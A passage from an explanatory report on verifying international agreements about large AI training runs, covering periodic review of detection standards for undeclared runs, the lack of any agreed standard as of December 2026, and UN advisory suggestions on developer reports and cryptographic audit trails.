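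Scheduled reviews would need to cover how large a dangerous run is and how well the sensors perform. A technical body could publish the new error rates and the cost of improving them, and a political body could then choose the standard. Gallagher's case for making more verification decisions jointly supports this arrangement, because each side's experts have an incentive to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. Daley adds that demands for new access should rest on tested evidence, which would make it harder for either side to keep raising the standard during negotiations.

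### What governments have agreed

As of December 2026, no known international agreement specifies what size of undeclared training run a verifier must be able to detect, with what probability, or how quickly. The European Union has a legal threshold and powers to enforce it, but these are not a detection standard. The halt treaty by Scher and colleagues remains a proposal.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief is official advice from independent scientists and does not commit the UN or its member states. The Board expects that sophisticated verification built into chips will take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing power. It suggests starting with developers' reports and cryptographic audit trails (records that a developer cannot easily falsify).
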